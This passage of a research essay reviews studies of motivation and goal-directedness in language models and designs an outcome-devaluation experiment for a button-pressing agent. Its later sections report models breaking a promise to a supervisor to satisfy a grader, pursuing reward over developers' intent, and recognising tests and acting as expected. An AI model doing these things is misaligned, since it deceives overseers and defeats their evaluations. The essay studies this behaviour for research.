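These results don't necessarily contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. In the essay competition, what happened to the pandas depended on how well the model wrote about something unrelated. In the bitcoin experiment, the action itself would have produced the outcome, just as pressing the left button produces blue tokens. The giraffe question had little to do with charity, but the model could see exactly which numbers would help the good cause. Preferences may therefore matter more when a model can see how an action leads to the outcome. The results may also differ because Zhou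 and Ackerman did not test the most capable models.

### Rewards, losses and "why bother"

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried more general incentives on five older models, including GPT-4o. They placed a short text before each task, such as a promise of a $1,000 reward for success or a warning that the task was probably too difficult and that "there is no point in trying hard".

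The discouraging texts reliably made the models' answers shorter and worse. The encouraging ones had mixed effects, although the threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it in four of the five models. When models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided tasks described as futile and more often chose tasks with a reward or punishment attached.

Stated stakes therefore more consistently affected a model's choice of task than its performance on the task. The discouraging texts also had a more consistent effect than the encouraging ones, as in Zhou and Ackerman's study. But telling a model there is no point in trying hard is very close to telling it not to try, so the result doesn't show that the model had come to value success less.

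Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41. In the forum discussion, someone answering a question about this study suggested that such a rating may just be a prediction of how well the model will do. A model asked to count from one to a billion has good reason to give a low rating simply because it is unlikely to succeed. The ratings also correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about how motivated a typical human would be, so models may partly be reproducing how people write about boring and interesting work.

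*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on their performance on difficult academic tests. Zhou and Ackerman's strongly worded prompt didn't help on such tests either, so models may already be making nearly as much effort on them as they can.

To find out whether a model has effort to spare, a researcher needs to know how well it could do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this from the model's performance on separate parts of a task. They then calculate:

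goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, the model's measuring skills should allow 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

"Goal-directed" here describes how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given, which differs from the term's meaning in devaluation research. A model could score 1 on this measure and still keep building after somebody had made tall towers worthless.

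In the experiment, each measurement of a block was inaccurate, but models could take any number of measurements. They measured each block fewer times when they had to go on to build a tower than when finding the block's height was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues then added a line to the prompt for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they remained well below what its measuring skills allowed. Its towers got worse when the added line was "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother".

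The first half of that discouraging line is close to a devaluation message, because it tells the model that the result doesn't matter. But the second half suggests making less effort. The experiment used both halves together, so it can't show which one caused the decline.

### Offering an outcome and cancelling one

Zhou and Ackerman found that an instruction changed what models did, but putting outcomes from the models' own rankings at stake on the same tasks did not. This makes it more plausible that models respond to a devaluation message in a prompt because they treat it as an instruction.

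But Zhou and Ackerman offered the models new outcomes rather than cancelling ones they were already pursuing. Someone might work no harder if their employer promised to donate to a charity they like, but still cancel their own monthly donation on learning that the charity was a fraud. The models had never worked to save pandas before the competition, so the study can't show what they would have done if saving pandas had been their goal and the project had collapsed.

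The study also measured how well models wrote, whereas a devaluation test measures whether an agent acts at all. An agent could write equally good essays for every sponsor and still stop pressing a button once the button's product became worthless. Nahum's models, for example, responded more consistently to the stakes when choosing a task than when carrying it out.

The rankings may not represent anything the models wanted. A model that chooses 60 pandas over one cockroach may be judging which outcome is better for the world, or answering as it thinks a decent assistant should. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, similarly argues that existing tests for states that work like pleasure and pain in language models don't adequately separate such states from preferences, value judgements and role-play.

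Even a real preference may depend on the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in standard preference tests with their choices in strategic games. In the tests, the models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games. Zhou and Ackerman's models gave little weight to their preferred outcomes while writing, but that result doesn't reliably predict how much weight they would give those outcomes in other settings.

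Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed an option's value without telling the model anything about it. They gave a model two meaningless "zones" and, while it dealt with one of them, added a pattern associated with good or bad states to its internal activity. They then removed the pattern and let the model choose a zone. The pattern still influenced the choice, partly by changing what the model had written about the zone.

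Berg and Kaiser also report that choices depended on the hidden pattern, and that this dependence was almost absent in a model trained only to predict text. The dependence appeared during later training on preferred and rejected answers. So training can make a model tend to choose according to a value that isn't stated in the prompt.

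## Designing a devaluation test for a language-model agent

Berg and Kaiser changed an option's value to a model without telling it anything, but the model had not first learned an action that earned that option. Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that includes this training. An agent learns from rewards to produce an outcome, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless, with or without announcing it, and a test without feedback shows whether the agent stops producing it. Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment, and no published study appears to have compared told and trained devaluation in the same language model. Their outline also does not solve some practical problems, such as how an agent could find out that a token is worthless without reading that it is.

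### Naming the claim and its rivals

Schulz and Scheuber ask researchers to name the explanation they are testing and its rivals, because a result that all the explanations predict can't distinguish between them. For the agent with two buttons, the claim might be that reward training has given it the goal of getting blue tokens. A researcher then has to show that the training changed the agent, that the change is more than imitation of people in its training text, and that the agent learned a goal rather than a habit of pressing left.

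Their own example concerns an agent that carries on. Gillan's patients with OCD kept responding for devalued fruit, and either weak goal-directed control or an excess of habit could explain this. The two explanations lead to different predictions for an agent that behaves the same way:

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the path from cue to response |
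|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | The agent carries on after brief and long training alike | Poor | It still carries on |
| Excess habit | It carries on only after long training | Intact | It stops |

A clear result would show that one of the explanations is enough to produce the behaviour in a machine that nobody built to produce it. That explanation would then be worth testing first in people, though the result would not settle which one is right for patients. With some additions, the same design can also examine an agent that stops.

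### Training the action by reward

The agent should learn to press for tokens by pressing the buttons and seeing what happens, because a later message could cancel an instruction in the prompt. The prompt should therefore mention only the buttons, so that the agent has to discover that the left one brings a blue token and the right one a red token. Both tokens should earn the same reward. The buttons also need neutral names and colours, since after blue tokens lose their value, an agent could avoid a blue button without knowing which token it brings.

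A researcher can copy a language model exactly, which is impossible with a person. The researcher can train one copy briefly and another at length, and keep an untrained copy as the baseline. Each starting model needs six trained copies if, for each training length, the researcher announces the devaluation to one copy, silently devalues the tokens for another and does neither for a third.

The researcher has to test each trained copy of the model many times. The researcher also has to repeat the training to produce more copies, because all the runs of one copy share whatever happened in its training and so can't be counted as separate agents.

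Schulz's experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used sixteen pairs of copies of a language model. Both copies in a pair received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. Both then learned a new task, carrying over only their weights from the first. The copy with control learned faster in all sixteen pairs. If control made no difference, that would happen about once in 65,000 experiments.

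A partner like this would also be useful in a devaluation experiment, because a copy that receives just as many rewards whatever it presses shows what reward training does by itself. However, Schulz's copies with control came to produce the rewarded sequence in nearly every episode, and their partners did not. The two copies in each pair therefore differed in what they had practised as well as in control, and practice is supposed to create habits.

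### Making the tokens worthless

The announcement can be a single sentence, "Blue tokens are now worthless", placed in the agent's context before the test. The experimenter has to consider what "worthless" means to the agent. If training has made blue tokens a goal in themselves, telling the agent that they buy nothing may have little effect, just as the resale price of crisps matters little to a hungry person. A message that each blue token now lowers the score is clearer, but only for an agent that pursues a high score.

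For the silent version, Schulz and Scheuber suggest setting the reward to zero in a separate phase. This is harder than it sounds. A common form of reward training has the model make several attempts at a task and compares each one with the average of the group:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts each bring a blue token, and blue tokens now earn nothing. All four rewards equal their average, 0, so every advantage is also 0. The model learns nothing from the phase, so it doesn't learn that blue tokens have lost their value. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a real case in which a small model earned no rewards on a search puzzle. Four training methods failed to teach it the puzzle, including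 three meant for such conditions.

The phase works better if red tokens still earn a reward of 1. If two attempts bring blue tokens and two bring red ones, the average reward is then 0.5, so the blue attempts have an advantage of −0.5 and the red ones +0.5. The model now learns, but it learns to avoid whatever action brought the blue token.

The agent therefore has to get the tokens without pressing the left button, for instance by taking them from two open trays. Carvalho and colleagues describe a human precedent for this kind of separate relearning in Momennejad's experiment.

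Even then, the training acts on the tendency to take tokens from the blue tray, and it may not lower the value of blue tokens to the agent elsewhere. A rat that has been ill after eating pellets will usually refuse them wherever it finds them, but a model may learn only that this tray is a bad choice.

Satiety has no obvious counterpart in a language-model agent. The experimenter could make each further token in an episode worth less, but the agent would then be learning a pricing rule.

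### Checking what the agent wants and knows

The manipulation check needs a setting that the agent hasn't met before. For example, a trader could offer it one blue or one red token, with no buttons or trays present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy took the blue token in 50% of offers before the silent phase and takes it in 8% afterwards. The devaluation then extends beyond the trays. If the copy still presses the left button as often as before, it resembles a rat that refuses the pellets but keeps pressing for them. If it instead takes the blue token in 48% of offers, the devaluation has failed, and there is no point in interpreting its presses.

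The experimenter also has to ask the agent which button brings which token, preferably in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't act as a reminder. A correct answer shows only that the agent has the information. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that moved through a small grid. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked.

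For the test, the experimenter stops all training and starts a new conversation in which pressing a button produces a neutral acknowledgement but no token or reward. For the copies that were not told their tokens had lost value, nothing in the conversation mentions the loss, so any change in their behaviour has to come from their weights.

In this phase, an agent stuck in a loop could keep repeating "left" and appear to have a habit. When Everitt and colleagues had models estimate the height of blocks, the weaker ones sometimes got stuck in loops, so the researchers reported medians to keep these runs from distorting the results. Many short conversations with one choice each would be safer than one long conversation.

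### Forecasting the result from the text

An agent may stop pursuing an outcome after an announcement that it is worthless simply because people in its training text do. Schulz and Scheuber call this extrapolation from the training text and propose measuring it with a forecast. A model that takes no part in the experiment reads the announcement and a statement of what the experimenter will record, then predicts the result.

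To keep the forecast independent, at least two models should make it, and none should come from the developer of the agent under test. A copy of the agent would share its weights, so a correct prediction might show only that the same model had answered a reworded question. Where possible, at least one forecaster should have finished training before the study appeared. Each forecaster predicts the result for a person who read the text and for a model that read it, under several wordings. The experimenter decides in advance how close a forecast must come to count as a match, based on how much the results vary between runs.

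Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a 2025 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, who had given GPT-4 a twenty-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range for little or no anxiety when it saw only the questions. After a story about an event such as a car crash or a military ambush, it scored in the range for high anxiety. If a relaxation text followed the story, the score fell partway back, which Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed to the relaxation exercise.

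Four models made forecasts, and all four said they did not know the study. Schulz and Scheuber set aside GPT-4o because OpenAI had also made GPT-4. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, were asked how a person would score after reading the texts. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, but they did not reproduce the score for every individual text.

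When Schulz and Scheuber reran the questionnaire on the four models, the rise and the fall appeared in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. This is a reason to look inside that model for the cause, though Schulz and Scheuber don't count it as evidence of anxiety. A forecast can also be wrong because of its wording or the forecaster's own training.

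As with Orne's check on people, a correct forecast shows only that GPT-4's answers can't settle whether it had an anxiety-like state. The announcement about blue tokens would almost certainly have the same problem. Forecasters may also expect an agent with longer training to carry on after the announcement, because textbooks describe habits this way.

Researchers have rarely checked for this kind of extrapolation. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce similar states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had ruled out extrapolation with a test, and none used forecasts or told copies. In 13 of the 43 studies, the study's own data supported an alternative explanation. In 12 of those 13, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content alone had reproduced at least part of the effect. Only three studies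 tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, coded the studies separately and agreed on the overall classification of 41 of them. No human has checked their coding. But the absence of forecasts and told copies is a simple fact about each study's design, and the models are less likely to have got this wrong than a judgement about whether the study's data support another explanation.

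### Giving an untrained copy the history in words

Schulz and Scheuber propose using a "told copy" for changes that come from training, because a forecaster can read an announcement but not another model's weights. The told copy is an untrained copy of the agent that reads a description of what happened to the trained one: the left button brought blue tokens, which earned rewards for a long time and later earned nothing. It keeps this description in its context and takes the same test.

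If the told copy stops pressing left just as the trained copy does, the researcher can't distinguish the effect of the training from that of a description. If the told copy keeps pressing left, the training did something that the description did not. To draw that conclusion, the researcher needs to show that the told copy can use a similar description on another task, because a small model may ignore any long description. Schulz and Scheuber also consider this result weaker evidence than a missed forecast, since reading something and training on it may have different effects for unrelated reasons.

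The nearest comparison is a study of beliefs about oneself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, all written as if by someone with a particular belief, such as that they were incapable. Models trained on this belief answered "I don't know" far more often than models trained on the opposite belief, even to questions that both could answer correctly.

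Wu and colleagues then gave untrained models the same belief in the prompt, as one sentence, as a description of a character, or as that description with 8 to 32 of the training examples. Across four tasks and four models, prompting reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 combinations. In the other two, both with Qwen3-8B, only training produced the effect. They compared training with the strongest result from several prompts, which favours prompting.

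A different measure did separate the two routes. Wu and colleagues had models choose between answers that expressed different beliefs, then adjusted for how similar each answer was in meaning to the training text. The effect of a trained belief remained after this adjustment, while the effect of a character description in the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02. So the told models may have been picking answers that resembled what they had read, even when they behaved like the trained models. A devaluation experiment would need a similar second measure in case told and trained copies press equally often.

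Reward training might also strengthen a character that the model learned from text, such as a keen player who collects everything. To test this, the experimenter can ask a copy without the reward training to play that character. The experimenter can also repeat the experiment with a model that was never trained on human language and so has no characters to draw on. The puzzle-solving models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built are close to this kind of model.

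### Silencing the path from cue to response

In a silencing test, the experimenter leaves the input unchanged and switches off the part of the network that links the cue directly to the press. If an agent that had ignored the devaluation now stops pressing, the text can't explain the change, because it was the same both times. Schulz and Scheuber take the idea from the experiment in which Amat and colleagues silenced part of the rats' brains.

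The experimenter first has to find that part. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current models rarely have separable components, because the same parts of the network take part in many different computations. They leave this column of their table untested where the path can't be isolated. The experimenter would also have to check that the silenced agent can still do unrelated tasks, since general damage could also make it stop pressing.

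The grid experiment shows that it can be hard to control a model's actions by editing its internal activity, even when that activity can be read accurately. Okcu and colleagues recorded the model's activity before it began to reason and could tell from it, with 100% accuracy, whether the model was carrying the key. Yet editing its internal activity during reasoning had only a limited influence on what it did. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision had a much stronger effect, and the model's choice then tended to follow the replacement text.

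In a model that reasons before it answers, the path from cue to response may run partly through the words it writes, so switching off one internal component could leave that path working. An experimenter could disable written reasoning for the test, but the agent may then behave differently.

### Comparison messages

The proposal has only one announcement, and adding others would help show what the agent is reacting to. The main message should name the outcome but not the action, as "Blue tokens are now worthless" does, so that the agent has to connect the tokens to the left button itself. A second message could devalue a token the agent has never earned ("Green tokens are now worthless"), and a third could raise the value of blue tokens ("Blue tokens are now worth double").

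The green message tests for general discouragement. Nahum's models did worse work after reading that there was no point in trying, and an agent might press less after any mention of worthlessness. The message about double value tests whether the agent responds to the direction of the change or reacts the same way to any news about blue tokens.

Models can act on text that has no bearing on their situation. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, gave models six possible actions and text that determined the right one. When Jia substituted text from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 95.8% of the time. That text contained the action to take, so it was more like an order than the message about green tokens is.

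The table gives invented predictions for how often the agent presses the left button rather than pressing the right one or waiting. The last column is for copies of the agent that went through the silent phase and read no message.

| Explanation | No devaluation | Blue worthless | Green worthless | Blue worth double | Silent phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 50% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
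| Instruction-following | 50% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Wording | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| General discouragement | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Habit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Jia's score is the rate of correct changes after relevant information minus the rate of needless changes after irrelevant information. Here, the experimenter can similarly subtract the press rate after the blue message from the press rate after the green one. The difference is 50 − 5 = 45 percentage points for pursuit and 30 − 30 = 0 for general discouragement.

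Only the silent phase can separate pursuit from instruction-following, because the two predict different behavior when there are no words to follow. None of the messages can do this, not even the one that raises the tokens' value. The messages are still worth including because, without them, a drop after the main announcement could be due to discouragement.

The predictions also depend on the agent pressing left about half the time at the start. An agent that already presses left every time can't press it more often when the tokens double in value. Equal rewards for both tokens should help, but reward training made the puzzle-solving models more decisive and could make this agent settle on one button. The experimenter would have to check the starting rate before devaluing anything.

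An agent may also both want the tokens and follow instructions. Suppose its pressing falls to 5% after the announcement and to 30% after the silent phase. The extra 25-point drop after the announcement could be obedience, or the silent phase could have lowered the tokens' value less. The trader's offers would help distinguish these explanations. If both copies refuse blue tokens equally often, obedience becomes more likely.

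### Experience as text and beliefs from documents

An easier way to give an agent experience is to let it act and keep a record of the results in its context. For example, the record might show that each time the agent pressed, it received a blue token and its balance fell. This method needs no further training and avoids the problem of zero rewards. But the agent receives this experience as text, much like an announcement, and it may extrapolate from a list of losses just as it would from a sentence about them.

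*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tests how 20 language models choose between gambles after reading either the stated odds or a list of past outcomes. People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience instead of a description. The paper calls any such difference in the models a description-history gap, and "history" is a more accurate word here than "experience". Giving an agent a record of falling balances would test whether it can work out a loss that nobody has stated, but it would not replace the silent phase.

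An experimenter could also train the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and reports about a game whose blue tokens have lost their value, then test it without mentioning the loss in its context. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that this kind of training instils a belief best when the documents are consistent and support the claim directly, and that their realism matters much less. The agent would still have learned about the tokens from words, but it would have no announcement to obey during the test.

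In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in its reward training, before any safety training. They tested whether the model did what its developers intended or what it believed the grader (the program that scores its work) would reward. One copy learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse.

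In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

This is the closest anyone has come to the proposed experiment, but it isn't outcome devaluation, because the documents changed which action would earn the grader's approval and not how valuable that approval was. Longer reward training made the model more responsive to the consequences of its actions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if repetition simply built habits. This result comes from a single training run on tasks that differ from button pressing, but it suggests that the long-trained copies may not be the ones that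 keep pressing after the outcome is devalued.

Højmark and colleagues put the two authorities in conflict because, in early trials that described only one authority's preferences, models assumed that other authorities shared them. One model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. An agent could similarly infer from documents about worthless tokens that its user no longer wants them, in which case instruction-following could again explain its behaviour.

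The remedy would also work for tokens. One copy of the agent could learn that blue tokens no longer earn reward but that users still want them, and another copy could learn that the tokens still earn reward but that users no longer want them. An agent that serves its users would collect the tokens in the first case and leave them in the second, while an agent that pursues reward would do the opposite.

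Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, its results slightly favoured the grader over users for the model trained to please users. A devaluation test needs a similar trial on two agents, one built to choose by the current value of the tokens and one built to press left regardless of that value. If the test can't distinguish these agents, its result for an unknown agent is weak evidence.

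### Suspicion of being tested

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In one of their selected examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. An agent that suddenly reads that blue tokens are worthless might also guess what the experimenter is looking for, and stop pursuing them because a well-behaved model would, regardless of how much it valued them.

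A model can have such thoughts without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. In about 5% of sampled episodes from ordinary training, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A test with two plain buttons and an announcement about tokens looks much more like an experiment, so suspicion could be more common there.

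The comparison messages only partly control for an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. If suspicion just makes the agent cautious, it should also press less after the message about green tokens. But an agent that has understood the purpose of the test could give the expected response to every message. The silent phase avoids the most obvious clue, although the trays, the trader and the unresponsive buttons might still look contrived. An experimenter with access to the model's internal activity could use a monitor like Anthropic's to detect signs of suspicion, then compare the runs that show them with the rest.
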